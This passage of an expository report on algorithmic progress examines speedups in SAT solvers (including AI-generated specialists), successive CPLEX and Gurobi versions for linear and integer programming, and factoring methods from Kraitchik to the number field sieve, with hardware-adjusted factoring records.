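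The specialists beat this baseline on 121 of the 189 families. On average, their PAR-2 score was 12 times better without checking the answers and 5 times better with checking. With checking, 14 percent of the families improved at least a hundredfold. An unsolved formula counted as 1,200 seconds, twice the 600-second limit, so the penalty can exaggerate a speedup on a single formula by at most a factor of two, which is too little to explain the hundredfold gains. It can also understate a speedup if the general solver would have needed days.

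Many of the specialist solvers identify the problem that a formula encodes. One family of formulas encodes the task of placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The specialist identifies the chessboard from the clauses, which a general solver does not do, then counts the rooks and rows and proves that the rooks cannot fit. Green and colleagues found no new algorithms among the specialists. The agents had matched methods already in the literature to the structure of the formulas. Much of this speedup was therefore available years ago, but writing 189 separate solvers would have been too much work.

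The approach has weaknesses. On one family, the specialist found its answers 917 times faster than the baseline, but the proofs took so long to check that it ended up almost four times slower. On another it was 10,000 times worse, because the test set contained a formula with renamed variables and the training set had none like it. When the researchers put specialists into five real systems, such as a package manager and tools that verify programs or circuits, only two outperformed the systems' existing methods on new problems. Writing a specialist also takes work, so it is worthwhile only if there are enough formulas to solve. In simulations, some form of specialisation was the best strategy for most families once there were more than 2,000.

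Whether these gains count as jumps depends on the task. If the task is to solve formulas from one family, about a quarter of the families had a jump, in which a single new program was more than ten times faster than the best general solver on the same hardware. SAT solving as a whole had no jump, because the average gain is less than tenfold once the answers are checked, and it comes from 189 different programs, most of which do not attempt the majority of other families.

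A general solver assembled from over a hundred prototype specialists is a fairer candidate. Green and colleagues report that it won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, presumably the ranking on formulas that have a solution, but they give no speedup. The overall winner of the main track was satsuma-iter+kissat, a version of Kissat with a tool for exploiting symmetry, which solved 276 formulas according to SAtRes. The formulas change each year, so this count cannot be compared with the previous year's 327. The organisers have created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular prizes, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

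The same experiment also suggests that little separates the recent general solvers. The 2026 winner was the strongest baseline on 21 percent of the families, the 2024 winner on 32 percent and the 2023 winner on 17 percent, so newer winners were not consistently better than older ones.

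## Linear and integer programming solvers, version by version

The SAT results come from many rival programs, tested on formulas that change between competitions. Linear programming and mixed-integer programming (MIP) allow a more controlled comparison, because the developer of CPLEX, a commercial solver, ran twelve successive versions on the same problems and the same kind of machine.

### How the solvers work

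*Linear programming* means maximising or minimising a linear goal under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on a desk and $400 on a cabinet. A desk takes three days of carpentry and one of painting, and a cabinet takes two days of each. The workshop has twelve days of carpentry and six of painting available. With x desks and y cabinets, it wants to maximise 500x + 400y subject to

3x + 2y ≤ 12 and x + 2y ≤ 6,

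where neither x nor y can be negative. The best plan is three desks and one and a half cabinets, for $2,100. If the workshop can only sell whole pieces, the problem becomes a MIP. Rounding down to three desks and one cabinet gives $1,900, but four desks and no cabinets give $2,000.

The allowed plans in a linear program form a flat-sided shape, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. The *simplex* method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner. A variant called *dual simplex* starts from a plan that breaks some constraints and repairs it, so it can quickly re-solve a problem after a small change, as MIP solvers constantly need to do. *Barrier* methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the inside of the shape.

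*Branch and bound* first solves the linear program without the whole-number rule. The answer, $2,100, is an upper bound, because adding a rule can't raise the profit. The half cabinet is not allowed, so the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most one cabinet and one with at least two. Their linear programs give about $2,067 and $1,800. The first still has a fraction of a desk, so the solver splits it again, into at most three desks ($1,900) and at least four ($2,000). Four desks is a whole-number plan, and no other branch can give a higher profit, so the search ends after five linear programs, though large problems can take millions.

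*Cutting planes* are extra constraints that remove fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Summing the two constraints above gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Desks and cabinets come in whole numbers, so x + y can be at most 4. With x + y ≤ 4 as a constraint, the first linear program gives four desks, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

*Presolve* simplifies the problem before the search starts. If the workshop also had a rule against making more than five cabinets, presolve would delete that rule, because six days of painting are only enough for three cabinets. On real problems, one deletion often makes others possible.

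### Twelve versions of CPLEX

Bixby ran the test in late 2007 and describes it in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). He recompiled every version from 1.2 (1991) to 11 (2007) for a bank of identical computers and allowed 30,000 seconds per problem. The 1,852 problems came from a library of 2,791 real-world models. In the slides for a later talk, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), he explains that he had removed easy problems, duplicates and a few whose linear programs were too hard.

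For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the problems that at least one of the two had solved, divided the older version's time by the newer one's, and took the geometric mean of these ratios. If a version ran out of time on a problem, he counted its time as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the eleven means gives a total speedup of 29,530 times.

| Step | Speedup | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
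| 1.2 to 2.1 | about 3.1 | 11% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 (1994) | nearly 5.5 | 17% |
| 6.0 to 6.5 (1998) | just over 10 | 22% |
| The other eight steps together | about 170 | 50% |
| Total | 29,530 | 100% |

The eight steps in the fourth row average a 1.9-fold gain, although version 6.0 brought hardly any. The two largest steps give a lumpiness of 39 percent, compared with 18 percent for eleven equal steps. Bixby attributes the 1994 step to the dual simplex method, which another mathematician had proposed forty years earlier but which had only then matured in software.

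### The jump at version 6.5

Version 6.5 meets the definition of a jump. The CPLEX team set out to add as many published but unused ideas as possible, and the release contained no single great new one. Researchers had been publishing methods for MIP for some thirty years, and commercial solvers had used almost none of them. Ralph Gomory described a cutting-plane algorithm in the 1950s. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified commercial solvers to use cutting planes and presolve, and solved real problems that had seemed out of reach. Until version 6.5, though, the companies still sold essentially the branch-and-bound methods of the 1970s, which got faster only because machines and linear programming did.

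In *1000X MIP Tricks*, Bixby (2012) breaks down the speedup from CPLEX 6.5 by feature, using 78 problems that earlier versions could not solve and the new version could solve in under 1,000 seconds. Cutting planes clearly mattered most, contributing a factor of 33.3, followed by presolve at 7.7 and a better choice of which variable to branch on at 2.7. Three other features contributed 1.3 or less each. These factors are much larger than a typical user would have seen, because the 78 problems are the ones that gained most from the new version.

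Version 6.5's tenfold gain was large but not far above the earlier trend. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 had brought a 17-fold gain in the seven years or so before it, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about six years. Versions 4.0 and 5.0 brought further gains in the same period, so 6.5 matched at most six years of earlier progress. Published knowledge had grown more gradually than the software had improved, and a company that added each idea as it appeared would probably have improved its solver more steadily.

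### What the total of 29,530 means

Bixby calls the total "projected", and it is much larger than the speedup measured in a direct comparison. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared version 1.2 with version 11 on 1,734 MIPs and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 times.

Part of the gap comes from the time limit. Version 1.2 solved 15 percent of the problems within 30,000 seconds, against 67 percent for version 11, so the time the old version would have needed is unknown for most problems. Counting those runs as 30,000 seconds makes 67.9 an underestimate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* argues that Bixby's total is conservative for the same reason.

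But multiplying the steps can also overstate the total. Suppose problem A takes 100 seconds with the first version and one second with the second and third. Problem B times out with the first two versions and takes 300 seconds with the third. The first step includes only A and shows a 100-fold gain. The second includes both problems, with no gain on A (a factor of 1) and a 100-fold gain on B, for a geometric mean of 10. The product is 1,000, but a direct comparison of the first and third versions shows a 100-fold gain on each problem. Each step covers only the problems that at least one of its two versions could solve, so there may be no fixed set of problems that gained the full product. The true average for a fixed set is therefore above 68, but it could be well below 29,530.

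The size of the 1998 step is also uncertain because it depends on the test set. Koch and colleagues report an earlier study in which Bixby's team compared version 5.0 directly with version 8.0 on 758 MIPs and found a speedup of about 12. That interval includes 6.5 and three other releases, two of which Bixby counts as significant improvements. On those problems, 6.5 either accounted for nearly all of the speedup or was somewhat less than ten times faster than its predecessor. It was still an exceptional release, but it may not pass the threshold for a jump on every test set.

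Bixby also had a commercial interest in showing fast progress. When he presented these results he worked for Gurobi, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that he was its chief executive. Gurobi's solver, which competed with CPLEX, first appeared in 2009 and performed about as well as CPLEX 11.

### Smaller steps since 2007

No later release in this line has come close to a tenfold gain. The largest step between Gurobi versions up to 2015 was under threefold, and the smallest was 1.3-fold. In 2012 Bixby put the total gain from version 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2-fold, but in 2015 he gave 12.8 for the same versions, which shows how much such figures can change when a company repeats its tests. The total reached 38.6-fold by Gurobi 6.5. Multiplying this by the CPLEX figure gives a gain of about 1.1 million-fold since 1991, or 1.8-fold a year. The 1998 step accounts for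 about a sixth of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

Gurobi now advertises a 92-fold speedup since version 1.1, only about 2.4 times the 2015 figure. This suggests that progress has slowed, but the two numbers may not be comparable because the company's library of test problems has grown from 3,550 to more than 10,000.

A change to a solver can barely affect its average speed but make individual problems much faster. In one model from a public library, the goal's value had to be a multiple of 0.5, and a version of Gurobi that used this fact needed 0.01 seconds instead of more than 10,000, a millionfold speedup. Another change, which stops two branches from covering the same plans, produced an equally large gain on one problem. It applied to 35 of the 510 models in Gurobi's test set, and the median improvement among those 35 was about 1 percent.

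Public collections of problems also record progress that a speedup can't measure. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that 35 of the 60 problems in the 2003 edition of the main MIP library had no known optimal solution at its release, and that only four still had none by the end of 2010. It also warns that practitioners mostly experiment with problems they can already solve, so developers tend to tune solvers to those.

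### Linear programming and a favourite example

In Bixby's tests of CPLEX from 1988 to 2004, linear programming algorithms became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 5.3 million times. Many specialists in the mid-1980s had thought that linear programming software could improve little further. For each problem, Bixby used the fastest of three methods (barrier, primal simplex and dual simplex), so the algorithmic gain includes the benefit of having more methods to choose from.

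Algorithmic gains in linear programming nearly stopped after 2004. Bixby reported essentially no improvement in the standard methods by 2012 and little by 2015. The methods had improved rapidly for about sixteen years, between two periods in which they changed little.

The most dramatic single case is a production-planning problem that the mathematician Martin Grötschel presented in a 2009 talk. Grace calculates from Grötschel's numbers that the speed of solving it about doubled every year from 1988 to 2003. Bixby's slides describe what appears to be the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On one 2.0 GHz computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500. All three versions used Dantzig's primal simplex method, so the gain came from carrying out an old method better.

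Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose the example because its speedup was large. Bixby's average for linear programming over almost the same period is thirteen times smaller, which supports her view. The timings are good evidence of what better software can do for one large problem, but poor evidence of what it does for a typical one. Government advisers have nevertheless since cited the example to argue for the importance of algorithms in general.

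### Twenty years of competing solvers

Koch and colleagues ran several solvers from around 2001 and several from around 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from each group, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single company's product.

| 2001–2020 | Linear programming | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 9-fold | 50-fold |
| Better hardware | 20-fold | 20-fold |
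| Combined | 180-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Problems solved by both groups within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |

The 50-fold gain is about 22 percent a year, far below Bixby's 80 percent. One reason is that the older group included CPLEX 7, which already had the improvements of version 6.5. Another is that the average covers only problems the old solvers could finish in a day.

The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on the 149 problems that no old solver could finish, and they solved 123 of them in less than ten minutes. A speedup that included these problems would depend mostly on how the analyst counts timeouts. On the 2017 edition of the library, counting each timeout as the time limit gives a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each timeout as ten times the 24-hour limit gives 1,647.

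When a MIP became much easier to solve, it was usually because the solver had fewer branches to search. An old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III examined 28,354 subproblems for one MIP and took 32 hours. A new solver on the modern computer examined one subproblem and took 2.67 seconds. After accounting for the 20-fold hardware gain, better methods made solving this problem about 2,200 times faster. For another MIP, the number of subproblems fell by little more than half, and better methods made it less than three times faster to solve.

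The ninefold gain in linear programming seems to conflict with Bixby's report of a standstill after 2004, but some of the gain may date from before then. Some also comes from software that makes better use of multiple processor cores. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while among the old ones, only the barrier methods of two solvers could use more than one. The ninefold figure therefore includes some adaptation to newer hardware, even though every run was on the same machine. Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical progress and note that individual methods often did not get faster, although the best choice among them did.

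### Solvers on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs work best when applying the same operation to large blocks of numbers, but simplex and barrier methods repeatedly solve systems of equations in which nearly all coefficients are zero. The survey *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* now lists GPU acceleration among the field's newer techniques.

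The change depends partly on *first-order* methods for linear programming, which avoid solving those systems. They start with a rough plan and a rough estimate of the value of loosening each constraint, such as allowing one more day of painting, and repeatedly adjust both. Each adjustment needs little more than multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a GPU does very quickly. But a first-order method may need a great many adjustments, especially when the answer must be very accurate.

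A test that compares a first-order solver on a GPU with a barrier solver on an ordinary processor combines any algorithmic gain from the first-order method with the hardware gain from the GPU's speed at multiplication. Running the first-order solver on the ordinary processor as well would separate the two, but it might show little or no gain from the method alone, since the method's main advantage is that it suits the GPU. Christiano raised the same problem about chess programs, where it is less extreme.

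Tests of a GPU solver for MIP show how software and hardware gains can get mixed up. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) reports results for NVIDIA's cuOpt on a benchmark of how well solvers find good solutions, where a lower score is better. On the same chip, a new version of the software cut the average score from 0.0887 to 0.0426, a pure software gain. In a second comparison, GAMS changed both the software and the GPU, moving from an H100 to the newer B200, and the score fell from 0.0651 to 0.0383. The second improvement was proportionally smaller even though it included better hardware, so the results don't show how much the newer GPU contributed. They also don't give a speedup, because halving this score doesn't mean finding equally good solutions in half the time.

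## Factoring: how each new method lowered the cost

With SAT and integer programming, the only way to find out how much a new method improves on earlier ones is to run it. Factoring also has formulas for how each method's work grows with the size of the number, so researchers can compare two methods on numbers that nobody has factored with both. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996), who invented one of the two sieves, explains where the formulas come from and recounts the history.

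### Two squares that differ by a multiple of N

As a schoolboy, Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8,051 in a contest and missed the shortcut. The number is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², so it factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Every odd number that isn't prime can be written as a difference of two squares and factored this way, but finding the squares is slow unless the two factors are close together.

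In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik loosened the requirement. To factor N, it is usually enough to find two squares, u² and v², whose difference is a multiple of N. N then divides (u − v)(u + v). Unless N divides u − v or u + v, each of them shares a factor with N, and Euclid's greatest common divisor method finds that factor almost instantly.

Pomerance's example is 2,041. The first square above it is 46², so the search starts at x = 46 and subtracts 2,041 from x² for each successive x.

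| x | x² − 2,041 | Factors | Odd exponents of 2, 3, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 0 1 0 0 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 1 1 0 1 |
| 48 | 263 | prime | discard |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 50 | 459 | 3³ × 17 | discard |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 0 0 1 1 |

A number is a square if all the exponents in its prime factorization are even. None of the six results is a square, but in the four useful rows each column of the last field contains exactly two ones. The product of 75, 168, 360 and 560 therefore has only even exponents, and it equals 50,400². It differs from (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² by a multiple of 2,041. Dividing 50,400 by 2,041 leaves a remainder of 1,416, which is v, and dividing 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 by 2,041 leaves 311, which is u. The difference between v and u is 1,105, which shares the factor 13 with 2,041. This gives the factorization 2,041 = 13 × 157.

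Some combinations fail. Using x = 41, 45 and 49 gives 601 and 1,440, which add to 2,041, so one bracket equals N and the other shares no prime factor with it. But at least half of all combinations work when N has two or more different odd prime factors, so a program can try another.

### Why the size of the candidates matters

John Brillhart and Michael Morrison made the search for a combination systematic. Their program fixes a list of small primes and keeps only the candidates that factor completely into those primes. Mathematicians call such numbers *smooth*, and each one supplies a *relation*, a row of zeros and ones like those in the table. Once there are more relations than primes, linear algebra always finds a set of rows in which every column has an even sum.

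With a short list, the program almost never finds a smooth candidate. A longer list makes smooth candidates more common but also increases the number the program needs, so the length is a compromise.

Larger candidates are also much less likely to be smooth. As a rough rule, a number with u times as many digits as the largest prime on the list is smooth with probability u^−u. That is one in 10 billion for a candidate ten times as long as the largest prime, and about one in 390 million for one nine times as long. Shortening the candidates by a tenth therefore makes smooth ones about 26 times more common. Later methods improved mainly by making the candidates smaller or testing them faster.

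### The continued fraction method

D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers proposed smaller candidates in 1931. Their method takes fractions a/b very close to the square root of N from that root's continued fraction expansion. The candidates are a² − b²N, and their size never exceeds twice the square root of N. For 2,041, the first four fractions are 45/1, 226/5, 271/6 and 497/11, which give −16, 51, −35 and 48. One extra column records the sign.

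Kraitchik's candidates, by contrast, keep growing as x moves away from the square root. After a million steps on a 100-digit number, they are about six digits longer than the continued fraction candidates. Brillhart and Morrison's version of the continued fraction method had its first major success in factoring the 39-digit seventh Fermat number, 2^128 + 1. In 1970 people could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers, and by 1980 they were starting to factor 50-digit numbers routinely, though faster computers helped too.

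In the late 1970s Richard Schroeppel worked out how the cost grows. Suppose the list contains k primes and a candidate is smooth with probability p. The program needs about k relations, so it must examine about k/p candidates. Testing each one by trial division takes about k steps, for a total of k²/p. If X is the typical size of a candidate, the best choice of list gives about exp(2√(ln X ln ln X)) steps. In this method X is close to the square root of N, which gives

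exp(√(2 ln N ln ln N)).

This estimate assumes that the candidates are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size, which nobody had proved.

### The quadratic sieve

Trial division takes about k steps on every candidate, even though almost all of them are useless. In 1981 Pomerance realised that a program could avoid this by returning to Kraitchik's simpler candidates, because their prime factors appear at regular intervals. For example, 5 divides x² − 2,041 at x = 46 and x = 49, and at every fifth number after each of those. A program can write out a long list of candidates and divide by 5 only at those positions. It does the same for the other primes and their powers. Any candidate that has been reduced to 1 at the end is smooth.

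There are about 78,000 primes below a million, so testing a candidate by trial division could take tens of thousands of steps. The sieve needs about three on average. This removes one of the two factors of k from Schroeppel's estimate and gives

exp(√(ln N ln ln N)).

By these formulas, removing the 2 under the root lets the quadratic sieve factor a number of about 89 digits with the work that continued fractions need for 50 digits. This agrees fairly well with Pomerance's statement that the new method doubled the length of the numbers people could factor. For a 100-digit number, the formulas differ by a factor of about two million. This factor is calculated rather than measured, and it ignores the continued fraction method's advantage of smaller candidates.

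That advantage made people reluctant to switch. Pomerance had designed the sieve entirely from its estimated running time, without numerical experiments, and he had a hard time persuading anyone to try it. Joseph Gerver used it on a 47-digit number, and after a conference in 1982 a group at Sandia Laboratories programmed it for a Cray supercomputer. There, Jim Davis found a way to switch to a new quadratic formula whenever the candidates became too large, and Peter Montgomery soon found a slightly better way. Neither change improved the theoretical estimate much, but Pomerance credits switching formulas with making the method much more practical.

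The quadratic sieve was also easy to divide among many computers, since each could work on its own formulas. Arjen Lenstra and Mark Manasse recruited volunteers over the internet, and a later volunteer effort factored a 129-digit number in 1994 using more than 10^17 elementary steps. The running-time formula gives several times that number, which is close for an estimate that leaves out all constant factors.

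### The number field sieve

In both of these methods, the candidates have about half as many digits as N. In 1988 John Pollard circulated a letter with an idea that led to much smaller ones, initially for numbers of a special form, such as those close to a high power. The general version starts by writing N in some base m and turning the digits into a polynomial. In base 12, for instance, 2,041 has the digits 1, 2, 2, 1, so the polynomial is

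f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1, with f(12) = 2,041.

This polynomial happens to split into (x + 1)(x² + x + 1), and setting x = 12 gives 13 × 157 straight away. Very few polynomials split, so the method usually has to continue.

The program next takes a root of the polynomial, α, and calculates with numbers of the form a − bα, where a and b are whole numbers. Because f(m) is a multiple of N, replacing α with m in any equation leaves it true up to multiples of N. Each pair (a, b) gives two linked numbers, a − bα and the ordinary number a − bm. If the program finds a set of pairs for which the product of the first numbers and the product of the second numbers are both squares, replacing α with m turns the first square into u². The second square is v², and the remaining steps are the same as in Kraitchik's method.

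To find such pairs, the program searches for values of a and b that make both a − bm and the *norm* of a − bα smooth. The norm is a whole number that serves as a measure of the size of a − bα. If N has eight times as many digits, the numbers tested for smoothness in the quadratic sieve also have about eight times as many, but those in the number field sieve (NFS) have only about four times as many.

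A number's norm can be a square even when the number itself is not. If i is the square root of −1, then 2 + i and 2 − i both have norm 5. Their product is 5, which is not a square, but its norm is 25, which is. The program can handle this by giving each prime its own column, even when two primes have the same norm. Leonard Adleman dealt with the remaining obstructions by adding columns that test for squares in other ways. For example, among the ordinary integers, −9 has only even exponents, but it leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and no square does that. A number that passes many such tests is very likely to be a square.

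Pomerance was not keen on Pollard's idea at first because it seemed to apply to so few numbers. On a flight to a conference in 1989, he estimated what it would cost for general numbers if somebody could overcome the technical problems, and the answer astounded him. The cost had the form

exp(c (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

with the power of ln N reduced from one half to one third. He, Joe Buhler and Hendrik Lenstra had worked out the remaining difficulties by 1990. The constant c is about 1.923 for general numbers and about 1.53 for the special ones.

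### Numbers with a small factor

Hendrik Lenstra's elliptic curve method, from 1985, is better for numbers that have one fairly small prime factor. It does arithmetic on a randomly chosen curve and finds the factor if the number of points on the curve modulo that factor is smooth. If it fails, it tries another curve. Its running time depends mainly on the size of the small factor, while that of NFS depends on the size of N. *The Jacobi Factoring Circuit* notes that the faster choice therefore depends on how small the factor is compared with N.

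Richard Brent used elliptic curves to factor the eleventh Fermat number, which has 617 digits, far too many for the sieves. This worked because, apart from one very large prime, the number's largest factor has only 22 digits. RSA avoids this weakness by multiplying two primes of similar size, so the records for these "hard" numbers were set with the sieves. Elliptic curves and the two sieves are all still used, for different sizes of number and factor, and Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* presents beating them as an open problem.

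### When NFS became cheaper

For a simple comparison, we can drop every lower-order term from the sieves' formulas. The two formulas are then equal when ln N / ln ln N is (64/9)², or about 50.6, which happens when N has around 124 digits. The table treats a d-digit number as 10^d.

| Digits | Quadratic sieve, steps | NFS, steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^15 | NFS about 3 times dearer |
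| 129 | 7.2 × 10^17 | 5.9 × 10^17 | roughly level |
| 150 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^19 | NFS about 3 times cheaper |
| 200 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^21 | NFS about 30 times cheaper |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^23 | NFS about 270 times cheaper |

Pomerance reports that experts agreed the quadratic sieve was the better choice for numbers below 100 digits and NFS for numbers above 130. Between those lengths, the better choice depended on the programming and the machine, partly because NFS is more sensitive to the amount of memory.

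The one direct check suggests that the table understates the advantage of NFS. In April 1996 a team used NFS to factor a 130-digit number in an estimated 15 percent of the computer time that the quadratic sieve would have needed. The formulas predict about 80 percent, which is about five times too high. If the same error applied at 250 digits, NFS would be about 1,400 times faster than the quadratic sieve, instead of 270 times.

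Whether NFS counts as a jump therefore depends on the size of the number. It easily meets the definition for a 250-digit number, but not for the 130-digit number with which it first took the record, where it reduced the computation by less than a factor of ten. Numbers with 250 digits were far too large to factor in 1996, but Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu has since factored one with 260 digits.

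A sudden improvement in theory can thus produce gradual gains in practice. The exponent fell from one half to one third during a single flight in 1989, but NFS took seven more years to overtake the quadratic sieve on record numbers. Its advantage then grew as people attempted larger numbers. Grace found that factoring records grew by 5.5 digits a year. At that rate, going from 130 to 250 digits takes about 22 years, and the advantage in the table grows by less than 30 percent a year. Most of the improvement was also unusable until better computers made it feasible to factor the larger numbers.

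### Refinements within NFS

The formula for NFS has hardly changed since then. Don Coppersmith proposed a version that uses many polynomials and lowers the constant from 1.923 to 1.902. Even in theory, this cuts the work of factoring a 250-digit number by less than half, and Pomerance says people had thought the idea completely impractical. Programmers have instead worked on parts of the method that the formula leaves out.

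A better choice of polynomial can speed up the search. Writing N in base m gives a polynomial that works, but another may produce candidates that are smaller or that small primes divide more often. A program can test many polynomials on small samples before choosing one for the main search. It can also use two polynomials of higher degree with a common root in place of the simple expression a − bm. In 1996, Pomerance described the search for good choices as a subject of current research.

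*Lattice sieving*, another of Pollard's ideas, fixes a medium-sized prime and examines only the pairs (a, b) for which that prime divides one of the two candidates. These pairs form a regular grid, or lattice, so the program can step through them without looking at the others. Dividing the candidate by the known prime leaves a smaller number that has to be smooth. Different primes can be assigned to different computers.

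The linear algebra at the end became a problem as the numbers grew. By 1996 a record factorisation needed a list of about a million primes and therefore a table of about a million rows and columns. Nearly every entry in such a table starts as zero, but ordinary elimination, which Brillhart and Morrison used, gradually fills it with ones. Montgomery adapted an iterative method that repeatedly multiplies by the original table, so the program only has to store the few nonzero entries.

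Some gains also came from adapting the sieve to new machines, as happened with chess programs. Herman te Riele credits bit operations and vector operations (which handle many values at once) with making sieving very efficient on modern computers.

Pomerance gives no speedups for these refinements, and it would be hard to work out how much each one contributed. A better polynomial makes smooth candidates more common, so the program can use a shorter list of primes, which makes the linear algebra smaller. The value of each refinement therefore depends on the others. Similarly, preprocessing helped Knuth's backtracking SAT solver far more than his CDCL solver. A comparison on fixed hardware would have to adjust the settings for each program.

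Researchers are still refining methods for factoring numbers of particular sizes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys (about 308 digits). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

### A proof that does not make factoring faster

*A New Provable Factoring Algorithm* (2014) distinguishes methods with proven running times from those whose running times depend on unproven assumptions, and notes that the second kind are the fastest in practice. The lack of proof matters little to people who factor numbers, since they can easily check the answer. But it left a large gap between how fast the number field sieve (NFS) appeared to be and the best running time anyone could prove for a factoring method.

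Google Research closed much of that gap on 25 November 2026. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that it posted six papers by Cogentic, a system of AI agents that worked without human mathematicians. The first of the two on factoring is *Unconditional Integer Factorization in Time L_N[1/3, O(1)]*. Cook (2026) explains in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization* that its algorithm makes random choices, so the running time varies, but any answer it returns is correct. The expected time has the same form as the NFS formula and rests on no unproven assumption. The best earlier proven result, from 1992, had the same form as the quadratic sieve formula.

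The constant c, which is inside the exponential, is just under 105 in the new bound, compared with 1.923 for NFS. For a 250-digit number, the new bound is about 10^1,300 steps, while trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take about 10^125. The new bound is lower than the one from 1992 only for numbers with at least about 18 trillion digits, by the same calculation that put the crossover between the two sieves at 124 digits. The algorithm may run faster than its bound, but Cook says it is slower than NFS.

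Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, read the paper slightly differently, as a proof about NFS itself, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). Cook's description of a new algorithm fits the much larger constant better. On either reading, recommended RSA key lengths do not change, because they rest on estimates of how fast NFS runs. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also rejected rumours that an AI company had a practical method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

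Google's second paper concerns factoring methods that make no random choices. 杨 describes it as the first to prove a subexponential running time for such a method, but whether it was first depends on the definition of "subexponential". Four weeks earlier, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, had proved that the running time of such a method can eventually grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of N, which meets one common definition. The previous best was about N^(1/5). Rousseau's method builds on a result from the day before that refuted a conjecture that the hardest SAT formulas need exponential time. None of these results reduces the computation needed to factor any number that people want to factor, so none is algorithmic progress in the sense used here.

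### Estimates for quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor a number in polynomial time, which means the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. Estimates of the machine needed for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, have since fallen as researchers improved the method. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million error-prone quantum bits, or qubits, running for eight hours. Gidney, a Google researcher, lowered the estimate in May 2025, according to The Quantum Insider's *Craig Gidney*. His new figure was under a million qubits running for less than a week. That machine is 20 times smaller but may run about 20 times longer, so the total work may not have fallen. In 2026 Google announced circuits for Shor's algorithm that need fewer resources, and proved it had them without revealing the design. Within about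 two months, André Schrottenloher of Inria in Rennes had constructed circuits with similar requirements, according to a Google post reproduced in Karetnikov's *PQC* (2026). His result does not translate directly into a new qubit count for RSA-2048. No machine yet exists that can run these improved methods, or the quantum algorithm for lattice problems that Aaronson describes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). Nobody can therefore compare the factoring methods on fixed hardware yet, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how fast and reliable the qubits will be.

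## Factoring records with the hardware accounted for

The longest hard number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 232 digits in 2009. Grace puts the average growth at 5.5 digits a year. She also found that the computing time behind each record had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, so the growth came partly from doing far more computation. The sieve formulas can be used to estimate how much of the growth the extra computation explains and how much is left for better methods and code.

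### Why record size is not enough

Unlike SAT competitions, factoring records have no rules about machines or time, so a team can use any number of computers for any length of time. As Grace says, the ideal measure would be how many digits people could factor in a fixed time, but nobody has kept that record.

A rough calculation can stand in for it. *General Purpose Factoring Records*, apparently a copy of the list that Grace used, gives the 1990 record as 116 digits and 275 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions per second. The 1990 team used the quadratic sieve. According to that sieve's formula, ten thousand times as much work would have raised the record to about 166 digits with no improvement in the method. The record in 2009 was 232 digits. So about 50 of the 116 digits gained in those two decades needed only more computation, from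 faster computers and more of them. The other 66 came from the switch to NFS and from better code.

An old method can also factor a large number if the hardware is good enough. In 1999, factoring the 155-digit number RSA-155 required NFS. In July 2026 Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, factored it again with a version of the quadratic sieve that runs entirely on GPUs. They needed about 700 GPU-hours, or a month on a single GPU. By the formula, this was over a hundred times as much work as the quadratic sieve's last record, in 1994. Someone who looked only at the length of the number might wrongly conclude that the quadratic sieve had caught up with NFS.

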